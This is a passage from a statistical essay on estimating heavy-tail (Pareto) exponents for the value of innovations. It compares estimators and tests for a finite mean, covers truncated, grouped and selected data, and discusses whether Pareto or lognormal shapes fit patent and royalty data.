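The generalised Pareto fit estimates a second parameter, which makes α̂ less precise. Its standard error is approximately α̂(1 + α̂)/√k, which is 1.7 times that of the Hill estimator at α = 0.7. The generalised Pareto fit is therefore preferable when the sample is large, or when fixed costs or fees shift the values and the threshold cannot be set high enough to make the shift negligible.

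Chen and Wang warn against a common check of this fit, which is to plot the average excess over each threshold against the threshold and look for a straight line. When α is one or less, the theoretical average excess is infinite, so the check fails in exactly the cases where the mean might not be finite.

Surveys often record values only in classes, such as 1 to 10 million euros. Maximum likelihood then uses the counts. Let the class boundaries be b₁, b₂ and so on, with the threshold at b₁. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) notes that the threshold has to be one of the boundaries. A Pareto tail puts the following share of the tail observations into class i:

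pᵢ = (bᵢ/b₁)^(−α) − (bᵢ₊₁/b₁)^(−α).

For an open top class, the second term is zero. The estimate is the α that maximises Σ nᵢ ln pᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of observations in class i.

Two classes are enough for a simple estimate. Eight of the ten values lie between 1 and 10, and two lie above 10. In a Pareto tail starting at 1, a share of 10^(−α) lies above 10, and setting this share to 0.2 gives α = 0.70. The estimate no longer depends on the exact size of the largest value, as long as it is above 10.

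Regression is a poor substitute for this calculation. Bottazzi and colleagues sorted 500 simulated values with a true index of 1 into 15 classes and fitted straight lines to the class shares or the cumulative shares. Tests using these fits wrongly rejected the true value about 60–70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The methods give fairly similar estimates for the ten values, apart from uncorrected rank regression, but their precision differs:

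| Method | Estimate of α | Standard error | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill estimator | 0.73 | 0.23 | Individual values and a clearly straight tail |
| Rank regression, uncorrected | 0.55 | 0.24 | Never, since the correction is free |
| Rank regression with rank − 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | Individual values and some doubt about the threshold |
| Generalised Pareto fit | 0.77 | 0.43 | Large samples, or values shifted by a constant |
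| Maximum likelihood for two classes | 0.70 | 0.27 | Values known only by class |

### Margins of error for the published exponents

Scherer and colleagues' table has no standard errors, but it gives the number of observations in each tail, k, so the standard errors can be calculated as α̂√(2/k). The intervals below are calculated this way from the table's right-tail exponents.

| Data set | Tail index | Tail observations | 95% interval | Entirely below one? |
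|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, German inventions | 0.87 | 81 | 0.60–1.14 | No |
| Patents, US inventions | 0.43 | 63 | 0.28–0.58 | Yes |
| Harvard licences | 0.71 | 30 | 0.35–1.07 | No |
| Six universities' royalties, 1991 | 0.64 | 153 | 0.50–0.78 | Yes |
| Six universities' royalties, 1992 | 0.65 | 186 | 0.52–0.78 | Yes |
| Six universities' royalties, 1993 | 0.61 | 214 | 0.49–0.73 | Yes |
| Six universities' royalties, 1994 | 0.65 | 233 | 0.53–0.77 | Yes |
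| Start-ups, Venture Economics | 0.97 | 136 | 0.74–1.20 | No |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh | 0.90 | 285 | 0.75–1.05 | No |
| IPOs, value in 1995 | 0.82 | 13 | 0.19–1.45 | No |
| Drugs of the 1970s | 1.22 | 23 | 0.51–1.93 | No |
| Drugs of 1980–84 | 1.36 | 17 | 0.45–2.27 | No |

Only the US patents and the university royalties have intervals entirely below one. The drug data are also compatible with an infinite mean, even though their estimates are above one.

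The formula assumes a pure Pareto tail and independent individual values. Some of the samples were grouped into classes, so their intervals are only approximate. Scherer and colleagues also appear to have used uncorrected ranks, so their estimates are probably a little low. Gabaix and Ibragimov's bias correction would raise the German patents from 0.87 to about 0.93, the Harvard licences from 0.71 to about 0.79, and the Venture Economics start-ups from 0.97 to about 1.02, just above one. The US patents and the university royalties would stay clearly below one.

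The choice of threshold is a greater concern for the university estimates. Their intervals are narrow because the tails include about half of all licences, and many of those may lie on the curved part of the plot. If the tail included only the top tenth of the 411 licences from 1994, it would have 41 observations. The interval would then include one if a modest steepening of the plot raised the estimate from 0.65 to 0.70.

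Pooling the four years would add little evidence, since many of the same licences probably recur from year to year. Bottazzi and colleagues simulated 500 firms over four years and estimated the index from the 500 largest of the 2,000 pooled values. When firm sizes followed a random walk and α was 1, the formula gave the Hill estimator a standard error of 0.045, but the true figure was 0.091. The test wrongly rejected α = 1 in a third of the samples.

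Pooling separate data sets makes more sense, but they must share the same index. The two venture capital samples together have 421 tail observations and a weighted average index of 0.92. The interval is about 0.80 to 1.05, which includes 1, so the mean could be finite or infinite.

### How many tail observations it takes

A 95% interval from the Hill estimator lies below one if α̂(1 + 1.96/√k) is less than one, which means that

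k > (1.96 α̂/(1 − α̂))².

The required number rises steeply as the estimate approaches one. If the estimate is above one, the denominator is α̂ − 1, and the formula gives the number needed for the interval to lie above one.

| Estimated tail index | Tail observations needed, Hill estimator | Tail observations needed, rank regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 123 |
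| 0.9 | about 310 | about 620 |
| 0.95 | about 1,390 | about 2,770 |
| 1.1 | about 460 | about 930 |
| 1.3 | 73 | 145 |

These are counts of tail observations. If the tail is the top tenth of the sample, an estimate of 0.9 requires a sample of about 3,100 innovations, four times as many as the German patents.

The numbers also apply only when the estimate exactly equals the value shown, so someone planning a study has to allow for chance variation in the estimate. If the true index is 0.7, a study with 21 tail observations will get an interval wholly below one only about half the time. An 80% chance of getting one requires about 55 tail observations, or about 680 if the true index is 0.9.

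In medium-sized samples, the choice of method can decide whether the interval for α lies entirely below one. If the Hill estimator had given the same 0.71 for Harvard's 30 licences, the interval would have been 0.46 to 0.96. The generalised Pareto fit needs many more observations to place the whole interval for ξ above one, which is equivalent to α below one. It needs about 120 if the estimate of α is 0.7 and about 1,390 if it is 0.9.

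### Tests for a finite mean

Several statisticians have developed direct tests of whether the mean is finite. A test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data clearly contradict it. Some of these tests take an infinite mean as the null hypothesis and others a finite one. With few data, both kinds may fail to reject, and an analyst who reads "not rejected" as "true" will then conclude whatever the chosen test assumed. An interval for α avoids this problem because it can include both values that imply a finite mean and values that imply an infinite one.

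Trapani (2016), in *Testing for (In)Finite Moments*, starts from an infinite mean. If that is true, the sample mean grows without limit as data accumulate and follows no fixed distribution that could supply a critical value. Trapani therefore adds artificial randomness:

1. Compute the sample mean and rescale it so that it does not depend on the unit of measurement. Otherwise, royalties in cents would give a mean 100 times as large as royalties in euros. Call the result m.
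2. Draw r random numbers from a standard normal distribution and multiply each by e^(m/2).
3. Count how many of the products are at most 1, and how many are at most −1.
4. Compare both counts with r/2. If m is very large, the products are so spread out that about half of them fall on each side. Counts far from half are evidence that the mean is finite.

Trapani's simulations support using r = n^(4/5) for a sample of size n, which is about 69 for 200 observations. If the mean is infinite, about half of the 69 products, or 34.5, should be at most 1, and chance varies this count by about 4. If the rescaled mean m is 1, the expected count is about 50, which is clearly too many for an infinite mean. With m = 10, it is about 35. With m = 3, it is about 41, which is within the range of chance, so the test often cannot distinguish a rescaled mean of 3 from an infinite one.

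Trapani acknowledges that testing for infinity with a finite sample is "bound to be conceptually unclear". An analyst uses the test to judge whether a sample moment is small enough to treat the true moment as finite.

In the simulations with a tail index of 5 and at least 500 observations, the test correctly detected a finite fourth moment (the average of the fourth powers) more than half the time. The fourth power of such a variable has a tail index of 5/4, so detecting a finite mean when α = 1.25 is roughly as hard. Most of the innovation data sets have fewer than 500 observations.

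The added randomness also means that two researchers with the same data can get different answers, an objection Degiannakis and colleagues (2022) raise in *Superkurtosis*. Anyone who uses the test, for instance through the R package *finity* by Heinrich and Winkler (2023), should at least repeat it with many sets of random numbers and report how often it rejects.

Sasaki and Wang (2020), in *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality*, take a finite mean as the null hypothesis. They subtract the smallest of the k largest values from each of those values, then divide by the gap between the largest and the smallest. In large samples, the distribution of the rescaled values depends only on ξ, the reciprocal of the tail index. They then use a likelihood ratio to compare how well values of ξ above and below one fit the rescaled values.

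Using the 50 largest values, the test detected an infinite mean in about 40% of simulated samples when α was 0.72 and in about 20% when α was 0.84. Using the 200 largest of a million values, it did so in 83% and about 43%, respectively. The simulated samples had at least 10,000 observations, far more than any of Scherer and colleagues' data sets.

The test has low power at k = 50 partly because it is so general. Like the generalised Pareto fit, it does not depend on where zero lies, so adding a constant to every value does not change the result. The Hill estimator has more power when the analyst can rely on a pure Pareto tail. With 50 observations and α = 0.72, its 95% interval would lie below one about 70% of the time.

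Fedotenkov's test also takes a finite mean as its null hypothesis. It draws many small resamples, for example 5 values at a time from a sample of 200. If the mean is infinite, one or a few enormous values usually dominate the full sample's average, and most resamples miss them. The test therefore rejects a finite mean if very few resamples have an average above, say, 90% of the full sample's.

In 10,000 simulated lognormal samples of 200 values with σ = 1, the test never wrongly rejected a finite mean. Fedotenkov also tested higher moments of the same data. Raising a lognormal variable with σ = 1 to the power j gives a lognormal with σ = j, so testing the jth moment of the first is equivalent to testing the mean of the second. The test wrongly rejected a finite mean in 0.2% of samples at σ = 2, 2.4% at σ = 3 and 6.5% at σ = 4.

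Fedotenkov simulated the infinite-mean case with a log-Pareto distribution, whose tail is heavier than any power law, and the test missed the infinite mean in only 1.5% of samples. An infinite mean is far easier to detect in that distribution than in a Pareto tail with α = 0.9, so the low error rate doesn't indicate how the test would perform on patents or start-ups.

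## How truncated, grouped and selected data change the estimate

The usual margins of error for a tail index allow for chance, but not for values that are missing or inexact. Innovation data often have at least one of four problems:

- Upper truncation means that values above some limit are absent, because they cannot occur or because nobody recorded them.
- Censoring means that the analyst knows only that a value lies beyond some bound.
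- Grouping means that the data give only a class for each value. An open top class, such as "over 100 million", is also a form of censoring.
- Selection means that an innovation's chance of entering the data depends on its value, or on something related to value, such as whether a company survived.

The table shows the value the Hill estimate would approach in a large sample if the true index were 0.7 and the analyst did not correct for truncation, grouping or selection.

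| Problem | What the analyst does | Hill estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation at 10 times the threshold | Uses the remaining values | 1.17 |
| Censoring at 10 times the threshold | Enters each censored value as exactly 10 times the threshold | 0.87 |
| Grouping into tenfold classes | Enters the geometric midpoint of each class | 0.58 |
| Grouping into tenfold classes | Enters the lower end of each class | 1.74 |
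| Selection that makes an innovation 1.6 times as likely to enter the data if it is worth ten times as much | Treats the sample as representative | 0.50 |

Censoring is easy to correct. The numerator of the Hill estimator should be the number of exact values, and the sum of logarithms should include every value, with the censored ones entered at their bound. The ten values from 1.1 to 80 gave a Hill estimate of 0.73 with full information. If the analyst knows only that the two largest exceed 10, the corrected estimate is 8/11.17 = 0.72, almost the same. Treating both as exact values of 10 gives 0.89, and deleting them gives 1.22.

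With grouped data, the direction of the error depends on the value used to represent each class. Pareto values are concentrated towards the lower end of a class, so the midpoint is too high on average and the estimate of α is too low. The error is small if the classes are narrow. With twofold classes, the geometric midpoint gives 0.69 instead of 0.58. Maximum likelihood for grouped data avoids the problem.

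Selection doesn't bias the estimate of α if innovations above the threshold are equally likely to be sampled whatever their value. The estimate is too low if the most valuable innovations are over-represented within the tail, perhaps because they are famous, and too high if they are under-represented, perhaps because owners won't disclose what their best patents earn.

### The truncated Pareto distribution

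If a Pareto tail starts at the threshold u and stops at a limit B, its survival function between the two is

P(X > x) = (x^(−α) − B^(−α)) / (u^(−α) − B^(−α)).

On logarithmic axes, this is nearly a straight line of slope −α at first, and it bends down steeply close to B. The mean is finite for any α because no value exceeds B, but α still describes how quickly values become rarer below that limit.

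The Hill estimator is the reciprocal of the average of ln(x/u), which for a truncated Pareto tail with b = B/u has the expected value

1/α − ln b / (b^α − 1).

The second term is the amount by which the missing values lower the average. At α = 0.7, the first term is 1.43. If values stop at 100 times the threshold, the second term is 0.19, the average is 1.24 and the Hill estimate is about 0.81. If they stop at 10 times the threshold, the second term is 0.57, the average is 0.85 and the estimate is about 1.17.

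| True α | Hill estimate, values stop at 10 times the threshold | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 1.34 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1.3 | 1.54 | 1.32 | 1.30 |

Truncation always makes the tail look thinner, so it cannot explain why most published exponents for innovations are below one. It could in principle explain an exponent above one. For a true index of 0.7 to produce the estimate of 1.22 for 1970s drugs, profits would have to be cut off at about nine times the threshold.

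In *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution*, Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska correct the bias by setting the average logarithm equal to the formula above and solving for α. They use the largest observation as the limit B. As B grows, the second term shrinks to zero and the solution approaches the Hill estimate, as Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues (2014) note in *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions*. The equation has to be solved by computer, but a few iterations starting from the Hill estimate are usually enough.

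For the ten values, the average logarithm is 1.37 and the largest value is 80 times the threshold, which gives α = 0.57. A positive solution exists only if the average logarithm is less than half the logarithm of the largest ratio, which here means less than 2.19. Otherwise the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale or concentrated towards the top, and no truncated Pareto with a positive α fits them.

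Aban and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 100 values with α = 0.8 and an upper limit of 10 times the minimum. Their estimator performed well, and the Hill estimator did poorly. The formula implies that the Hill estimates would centre on about 1.22. On data with no truncation, the Hill estimator did better than theirs.

The corrected estimate is always below the Hill estimate, even when no data are missing, because the method treats the largest value in the sample as the truncation point. For an untruncated Pareto tail, the gap is typically about 5% with 80 tail observations and 15% or more with ten. An analyst who always applies the correction will therefore find an index below one a little too often.

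### Checking whether a tail is truncated

Aban and colleagues offer a simple test. Under the ordinary Hill fit, the expected number of observations above the largest one is

k (u/largest)^α̂,

where k is the number of tail observations. If the fit predicts several values beyond the largest and the sample has none, something has cut the tail short. The p-value is e raised to minus this expected number, so an expected number above 3 gives a p-value below 0.05. For the ten values the expected number is 0.40 and the p-value is 0.67, so there is no sign of truncation, and the Hill estimate of 0.73 is preferable to the corrected 0.57.

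If the true index is 0.7, the test needs roughly 40 tail observations for an even chance of detecting a limit at 10 times the threshold, and roughly 100 for a limit at 100 times the threshold. Harvard's licences and the two drug samples all have fewer tail observations than that.

A low p-value shows only that a pure Pareto fits badly, which could also happen if the data were lognormal, so Aban and colleagues recommend checking the fit on a graph. In one example, they analysed the differences between 2,618 measurements of how easily water passes through the ground at a site in Mississippi. With the 300 largest differences, the Hill estimate was 1.15 and the estimate corrected for truncation was 0.94, with a p-value of 0.0001. With the 50 largest, the two estimates were 1.90 and 1.17. The Hill estimate rose far more as the threshold increased, as expected if the data were truncated, because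 a higher threshold is closer to the limit.

Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, developed a version of the rank plot that straightens a truncated tail. It relies on D, the number of cases beyond the limit for each case within it. If α is 0.7 and the whole sample lies in the tail, a limit at 10 times the threshold gives D = 0.25, or one missing case for every four in the data. For a truncated Pareto, P(X > x) + D is proportional to x^(−α), so adding D back restores the straight line. The steps are:

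1. Estimate α with the truncated formula and compute R = u/largest.
2. Estimate D as the share of the sample in the tail times (R^α̂ − 1/(k + 1)) / (1 − R^α̂), and set it to zero if the result is negative.
3. Plot the logarithm of (rank/n + D) against the logarithm of value, where n is the sample size.

If this plot is straight and the ordinary one bends near the top, truncation is a good explanation for the bend. If D is zero, the two plots are the same. For the ten values, the estimate of D is slightly negative, so the ordinary plot doesn't need straightening.

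Beirlant and colleagues applied the method to the 124 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that killed at least 1,000 people. For the 21 deadliest, the Hill estimate was 0.90 and the truncated estimate was 0.43. The modified plot was convincingly straight with a limit of around 400,000 deaths, but the test by Aban and colleagues was only borderline significant with few observations. The truncated model fitted 2,296 wildfires in Alberta much better than an untruncated one, but there was no significant truncation in 2,627 wildfires in Portugal.

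They propose a second test. In an untruncated Pareto tail, (u/x)^α is equally likely to take any value between zero and one, so it averages one half. If the average, computed with the Hill estimate, is clearly below one half, the tail is probably truncated. In simulations with 400 values and α = 0.5, both tests strongly rejected an untruncated tail when the limit was 100 times the minimum. When the limit was 10,000 times the minimum, the test by Aban and colleagues rejected it more clearly than the second test did.

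A doubtful largest value, such as the billion-mark German patent, is a problem for any method that uses the largest value as the limit. The method in the 2014 paper by Beirlant and colleagues lets the analyst drop the top few values and treat the largest remaining one as the limit. In the ten-value example, dropping the largest value, 80, changes this method's estimate only from 0.57 to 0.55. The ordinary Hill estimate jumps to 0.97 because it does not adjust for the gap left by the dropped value.

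An analyst who finds truncation still has to decide whether the limit is real or exists only in the records. Aban and colleagues show the difference using daily rainfall in Tombstone, Arizona, where they estimated the amount exceeded on only one rainy day in a thousand. If the upper limit is real, the estimate is 65.5 mm. If the limit comes only from the way rain was measured, the same α without a limit gives 92.8 mm. The ordinary Pareto fit gives 71.4 mm. For innovations, the estimate without a limit would be the appropriate one if a survey had missed the best patents.

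### When a limit matters for the sample at hand

The value of every real innovation has some upper limit. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding Heavy Tails in a Bounded World*, show that this limit may make no practical difference. Its effect depends on how many observations would have exceeded it had it not existed. On average this number is n × P(X > B), where n is the sample size, B is the limit and P is taken from the unlimited distribution. Truncation is soft if this number goes to zero as the sample and the limit grow together, and hard if it goes to infinity. In their model, a value that would have exceeded the limit is replaced by one at the limit or slightly above it.

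Under soft truncation, the sample total has the same limiting distribution as it would without truncation. If the tail index α is below one, the average therefore keeps rising and jumping as data accumulate. Under hard truncation, the total approaches a normal distribution and the average stabilizes.

Even in a single data set of fixed size, the expected number of observations that reach an upper limit is a useful guide to how much the limit matters. Suppose the tail index α is 0.7 above a threshold of $1 million, and no innovation can be worth more than $100 trillion, about a year of world output. An innovation above the threshold then has about a one in 400,000 chance of reaching the limit, so the average of a sample of 400 would be just as erratic as if values were unlimited. If instead a contract capped every payment at 100 times the threshold, about 16 of the 400 would reach the cap,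 and the average payment would have a standard error of about 10%.

Hard truncation also affects the choice of threshold for the Hill estimator. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky prove that the estimator still approaches the right value if k is much larger than the number of observations piled up at the limit and much smaller than the whole sample. They suggest

k = n × (share of observations above γ times the largest)^β,

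where the analyst chooses γ and β between zero and one. With 1,000 observations, of which 20 exceed half the largest, γ = β = 0.5 gives k = 141. Chakrabarty (2010), in *Asymptotic Normality of Hill Estimator for Truncated Data*, shows that the usual standard error, α̂/√k, remains valid for this choice under hard truncation and some further conditions, but concedes that the conditions are hard to check. One of them is that the Pareto shape extends down to the chosen threshold. Innovation data bend at low values, so a larger k can replace one bias with another.

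Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky also provide a test of soft against hard truncation. The analyst raises every value to a power A larger than α, then divides the sum of the results by the largest of them. A high ratio means many observations lie near the maximum, as they would if a limit had cut them off. For A = 2 and any α up to 1.4, the analyst can reject soft truncation at the 5% level if the ratio is above 8.2.

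The ratio is 1.05 for the ten values, so the test does not reject soft truncation. For the 110 IPO investments that Scherer and colleagues studied, the published totals and the three largest values imply a ratio of at most about 5.5, so the test would not reject soft truncation there either.

### Selection and grouping in the innovation data

Several innovation data sets do not look truncated. Scherer and colleagues mention that in the German patents, the Harvard royalties and the drug profits, the largest value is some distance above the rest. An upper limit would instead crowd the largest values together. The plots do bend, but not only at the top.

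The patents are a selected sample, because they include only those that owners renewed to full term. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* confirms that these were significantly more valuable than patents that lapsed earlier. Most of the missing patents therefore probably had low values, and leaving them out would change the slope for the whole sample but not the tail index. The sample also cannot show what share of all patents reaches the tail.

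The tail itself could be affected if some patents earned a lot for a few years and then became obsolete, so their owners stopped paying renewal fees. If this was more common among moderately valuable patents than among the most valuable, the estimate of α is too low. The fees were small compared with the value of a patent worth millions, so the effect is probably modest.

The top value class in the US patent data has no upper limit. To estimate the share of value in the top tenth of patents, Scherer and colleagues assumed that patents in this class averaged either $200 million or $250 million, which gave shares of 81% and 85%. The tail index of 0.43 appears to come from the counts at the class boundaries, in which case the assumption does not affect it.

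The assumed averages are hard to reconcile with a tail index (α) of 0.43, though. If values in an open-ended class follow a Pareto distribution that starts at L and has a finite average A, then α = A/(A − L), which is always above one. If the class began at $100 million, for example, averages of $200 million and $250 million would imply indices of 2 and 1.67. At α = 0.43, the class has no finite theoretical average, so the share of value in the top tenth is much less certain than the range of 81% to 85% suggests.

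The IPO exponents cover only companies that survived to the end of 1995. Of the original 110 companies, 52 survived, 23 merged or were bought, and 35 left the exchange, often through bankruptcy. An initial $1,000 investment became, on average, about $8,000 in a survivor, $4,200 in an acquired company and $600 in a delisted one. Leaving out the delisted companies removes mostly low values and should hardly affect the tail.

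Acquisitions censor the data because a takeover ends a company's separate growth, and nobody knows what it would have become. If buyers had taken over many companies that would have become very valuable, the tail of the survivors would look too thin. But only five of the 23 acquired companies had outperformed the NASDAQ index before being acquired, and only one had done well enough to count among the most valuable tenth.

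Scherer and colleagues missed Microsoft in their original search and later added it as the 53rd company. It belongs in the sample because it went public in March 1986, but adding it still introduces a selection effect. A $1,000 investment in Microsoft had grown to $129,958, more than in any other company, and an obscure company missed by the same search would probably never have been added. Including Microsoft without any obscure companies the search missed makes the estimated tail heavier.

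The drug estimates have the opposite bias if best-selling drugs earned higher margins than the constant margin assumed. Scherer and colleagues also suggest that drugs look less skewed because several patents often protect one drug. Adding up the values of a few patents per drug would lower the share of value in the top tenth, but it would not change the index of the far tail, because when a total is very large, most of it comes from one patent. It could still raise the estimated index in samples this small.

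### How the exponent changes with age

The date of measurement can change an estimate as much as any of these problems. The slope for the 13 most valuable IPO companies, for example, fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995. Thirteen observations are too few to place either value clearly above or below one, since the intervals run from 0.29 to 2.21 for 1987 and from 0.17 to 1.27 for 1995. The decline is more credible than either value, because the slope for all 53 companies also fell, from 0.96 to 0.47.

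Scherer and colleagues produced a similar decline with a simple simulation. They gave 100 imaginary companies the same starting value and the same distribution of random monthly growth, with a mean of 1.03% and a standard deviation of 18.6%. The slope for the 25 most valuable companies fell from 2.29 after two years to 1.23 after four, 1.07 after six and 1.00 after ten. The theoretical mean was finite throughout, so a falling exponent does not show that the mean has become infinite.

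The decline follows from how random growth accumulates. The standard deviation of the logarithm of value grows with the square root of time, so the fitted slope is roughly inversely proportional to that square root. The IPO companies had been public for about three years on average at the end of 1987, seven in 1991 and eleven in 1995. Given the 1987 slope of 1.25, this rule predicts slopes of about 0.8 in 1991 and 0.65 in 1995, not far below the actual 0.95 and 0.72. It also implies the slope would have kept falling after 1995, so none of these figures is a final exponent for start-ups.

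Harvard's royalty data also cover licences of different ages, and the recent ones had earned only part of their eventual royalties by 1995. If the fraction earned by then did not depend on a licence's eventual success, the tail index would be unaffected, because multiplying values by an independent fraction between zero and one shifts the tail without changing its slope. But if the most successful licences took longest to pay off, their royalties up to 1995 would understate their eventual lead, and the estimate of 0.71 would be too high for lifetime royalties.

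## How to tell a Pareto tail from a lognormal one

An exponent below one implies an infinite mean only if the Pareto shape continues beyond the data. A lognormal always has a finite mean, yet its slope on logarithmic axes can stay below one over nearly the whole range of a sample. Anyone using a published exponent therefore has to check whether the same data could have come from a lognormal.

### A lognormal with a slope below one

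Suppose that values are lognormal and their logarithms have a standard deviation σ of 2.5. The mean is then 23 times the median. At z standard deviations above the median on the log scale, the slope of the survival function, without its minus sign, is

φ(z) / (σ(1 − Φ(z))),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The slope rises steadily with z.

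| Share of draws above the value | Value, in multiples of the median | Slope at that value | Hill estimate from all draws above it | Share of the mean above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 25% | 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 97% |
| 10% | 25 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 89% |
| 5% | 61 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 80% |
| 1% | 336 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 2,270 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 28% |

The slope passes one at about the top 1.6% of draws. A sample of 100 typically has only one or two values beyond that point, so it is hard to tell from such a sample whether the curve ever gets steep enough for a finite mean.

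The mean exists, but it is hard to estimate from data because half of it comes from the top 0.6% of draws, and 54% of samples of 100 contain no value that large. Reducing the standard error of the sample average to 10% of the mean takes about 52,000 draws.

An analyst who is willing to assume a lognormal can estimate the mean much more precisely by estimating μ and σ from the logarithms and computing e^(μ + σ²/2). With 100 draws, one standard error is a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. That precision depends on the assumption, because the formula extrapolates to a far tail that the sample doesn't contain.

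Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, explain why a wide lognormal looks straight on a log-log plot. They rewrite its density as a power of x whose exponent changes slowly with ln x. Between X and λX, this exponent rises by ln λ/(2σ²). At σ = 3.4, it rises by only 0.3 over a thousandfold range, while at σ = 1.25 it rises by 1.5 over a hundredfold range. The slope at a point changes twice as fast, but at σ = 3.4 that is still only 0.6 over a thousandfold range, which is hard to see in a few dozen scattered points.

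A σ of 2.5 is realistic for innovations. In a lognormal, the top tenth of cases holds a share Φ(σ − 1.28) of the total value, so the 88% share for the German patents implies a σ of about 2.5. *The Value of European Patents* matches a σ of about 2.1, for which the slope passes one at around the top 4 or 5% of cases.

The next table compares four of the exponents that Scherer and colleagues published with the average that their method, rank regression, would give for a lognormal with σ = 2.5. The expected values treat the same share of the sample as the tail and allow roughly for the method's small-sample bias.

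| Data set | Share of sample in the tail | Published exponent | Expected from the lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, German inventions | 10% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Patents, US inventions | 28% | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Harvard licences | 25% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Six universities' royalties | 44–57% | 0.61–0.65 | 0.59–0.65 |

A single lognormal, which has a finite mean, reproduces three of the four estimates, including the one for university royalties. The royalties' narrow 95% intervals below one looked like some of the firmest evidence for an infinite mean, but they account for sampling error and not for the possibility that the tail is curved on a log-log plot. The lognormal does not reproduce the estimate for US patents. Even the upper end of that interval, 0.58, is below the 0.73 expected under the lognormal. The patent values were grouped into classes and the interval is approximate, but the data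 do suggest a heavier tail than this lognormal's.

The two shapes give very different forecasts for values beyond the data. Suppose one analyst fits a Pareto tail with α = 0.87 to the top tenth of patents and another uses the lognormal with σ = 2.5. The table shows the chance that a patent in the top tenth is worth more than a given multiple of the threshold.

| Multiple of the threshold | Pareto, α = 0.87 | Lognormal, σ = 2.5 |
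|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 112 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 290,000 |

Among 81 tail patents, the Pareto distribution predicts that 1.5 will be worth more than 100 times the threshold, and the lognormal predicts 0.7. No test could tell these predictions apart, yet the two distributions' predictions for patents worth 10,000 times the threshold differ by a factor of almost 100. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* gives the same warning about large earthquakes and meteor impacts.

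### The dispute over patent values

Harhoff and colleagues compared three distributions on the German patents that owners had renewed to full term. The candidates were the Pareto, the lognormal and the Singh–Maddala distribution, whose survival function is

P(X > x) = (1 + (x/b)^a)^(−q).

After several tests, they concluded that the lognormal described the values best.

The result for the Singh–Maddala is more informative than the one for the Pareto. A pure Pareto is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it will fit any curved data worse than a lognormal does, whatever the far tail looks like. The Singh–Maddala can curve at low values and still end in a power-law tail, with index aq, so its worse fit is some evidence against such a tail. The evidence isn't decisive, because most patents in such a sample lie at the lower end, and a better fit there can outweigh a worse fit among the few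 most valuable.

Whether a Pareto or a lognormal fits better depends heavily on where the tail is assumed to start. Sanditov (2005) reports in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories* that Harhoff and colleagues counted every patent worth more than DM 23,000 as part of the tail. That is only 1.4 times what each owner had paid in renewal fees, so the tail probably included most of the patents. Silverberg and Verspagen replied that a Pareto fits better than a lognormal if the lower bound is set correctly.

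Both findings can be true, since a distribution can be close to lognormal for most of its range and have a Pareto tail at the top. Silverberg and Verspagen's reply shows that the threshold matters, but because they used other data, it doesn't show whether the German patents have a Pareto tail or where one would begin.

Scherer's 1996 working paper found a distribution closer to lognormal than to Pareto. Scherer softened this conclusion in the published version of 1998, which added a third sample of start-ups and preliminary results for the German patents, and reported that some data sets were close to lognormal and others were Paretian. In 2000, Scherer and colleagues still judged that a lognormal fit the richest data best overall.

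### Tests that compare the two shapes

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* sets out a widely used procedure:

1. Choose a threshold and estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood.
2. Test whether a power law is plausible at all. Measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Then simulate many data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resample the real data below it, refit each one, and measure its gap. The p-value is the share of simulated gaps that exceed the real one. If it is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
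3. Compare the power law with the lognormal. Compute the likelihood of the tail data under each, take the logarithm of the ratio, and divide it by its estimated standard deviation. A result far from zero favours one shape, and a result near zero means that the data cannot decide.

Each simulated data set needs its own fitted curve because the real data were also compared with a curve fitted to them. About 2,500 simulations give a p-value accurate to roughly 0.01.

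Step 2 has little power in small samples. In simulations with 100 or fewer observations, the average p-value stayed above 0.1 even when the data came from an exponential distribution or a lognormal with σ = 2. With Harvard's 118 licences, for example, we would learn almost nothing about the shape of the distribution from a high p-value.

Step 3 is often inconclusive, even in large samples. Of 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, 17 passed step 2, but step 3 ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24. For citations to scientific papers, with 3,455 observations in the tail, the comparison was almost exactly a tie. The one exception, the sizes of files sent over the web, had failed step 2, so the power law was only the better of two bad fits. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) also warns that the better fit can still be a bad one, because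 a likelihood ratio only ranks the two candidates.

There is a structural reason why the lognormal is so hard to rule out. A lognormal cut off below a threshold u has a density proportional to

(1/x) exp(−α ln(x/u) − β (ln(x/u))²).

If β is zero, this is a Pareto tail with index α. A lognormal fitted only to the tail can therefore imitate any Pareto tail as closely as needed. An analyst can use data to reject the Pareto in favour of the lognormal, but cannot reject the lognormal in favour of the Pareto without also restricting which lognormals count as reasonable, for instance to those that fit the rest of the sample.

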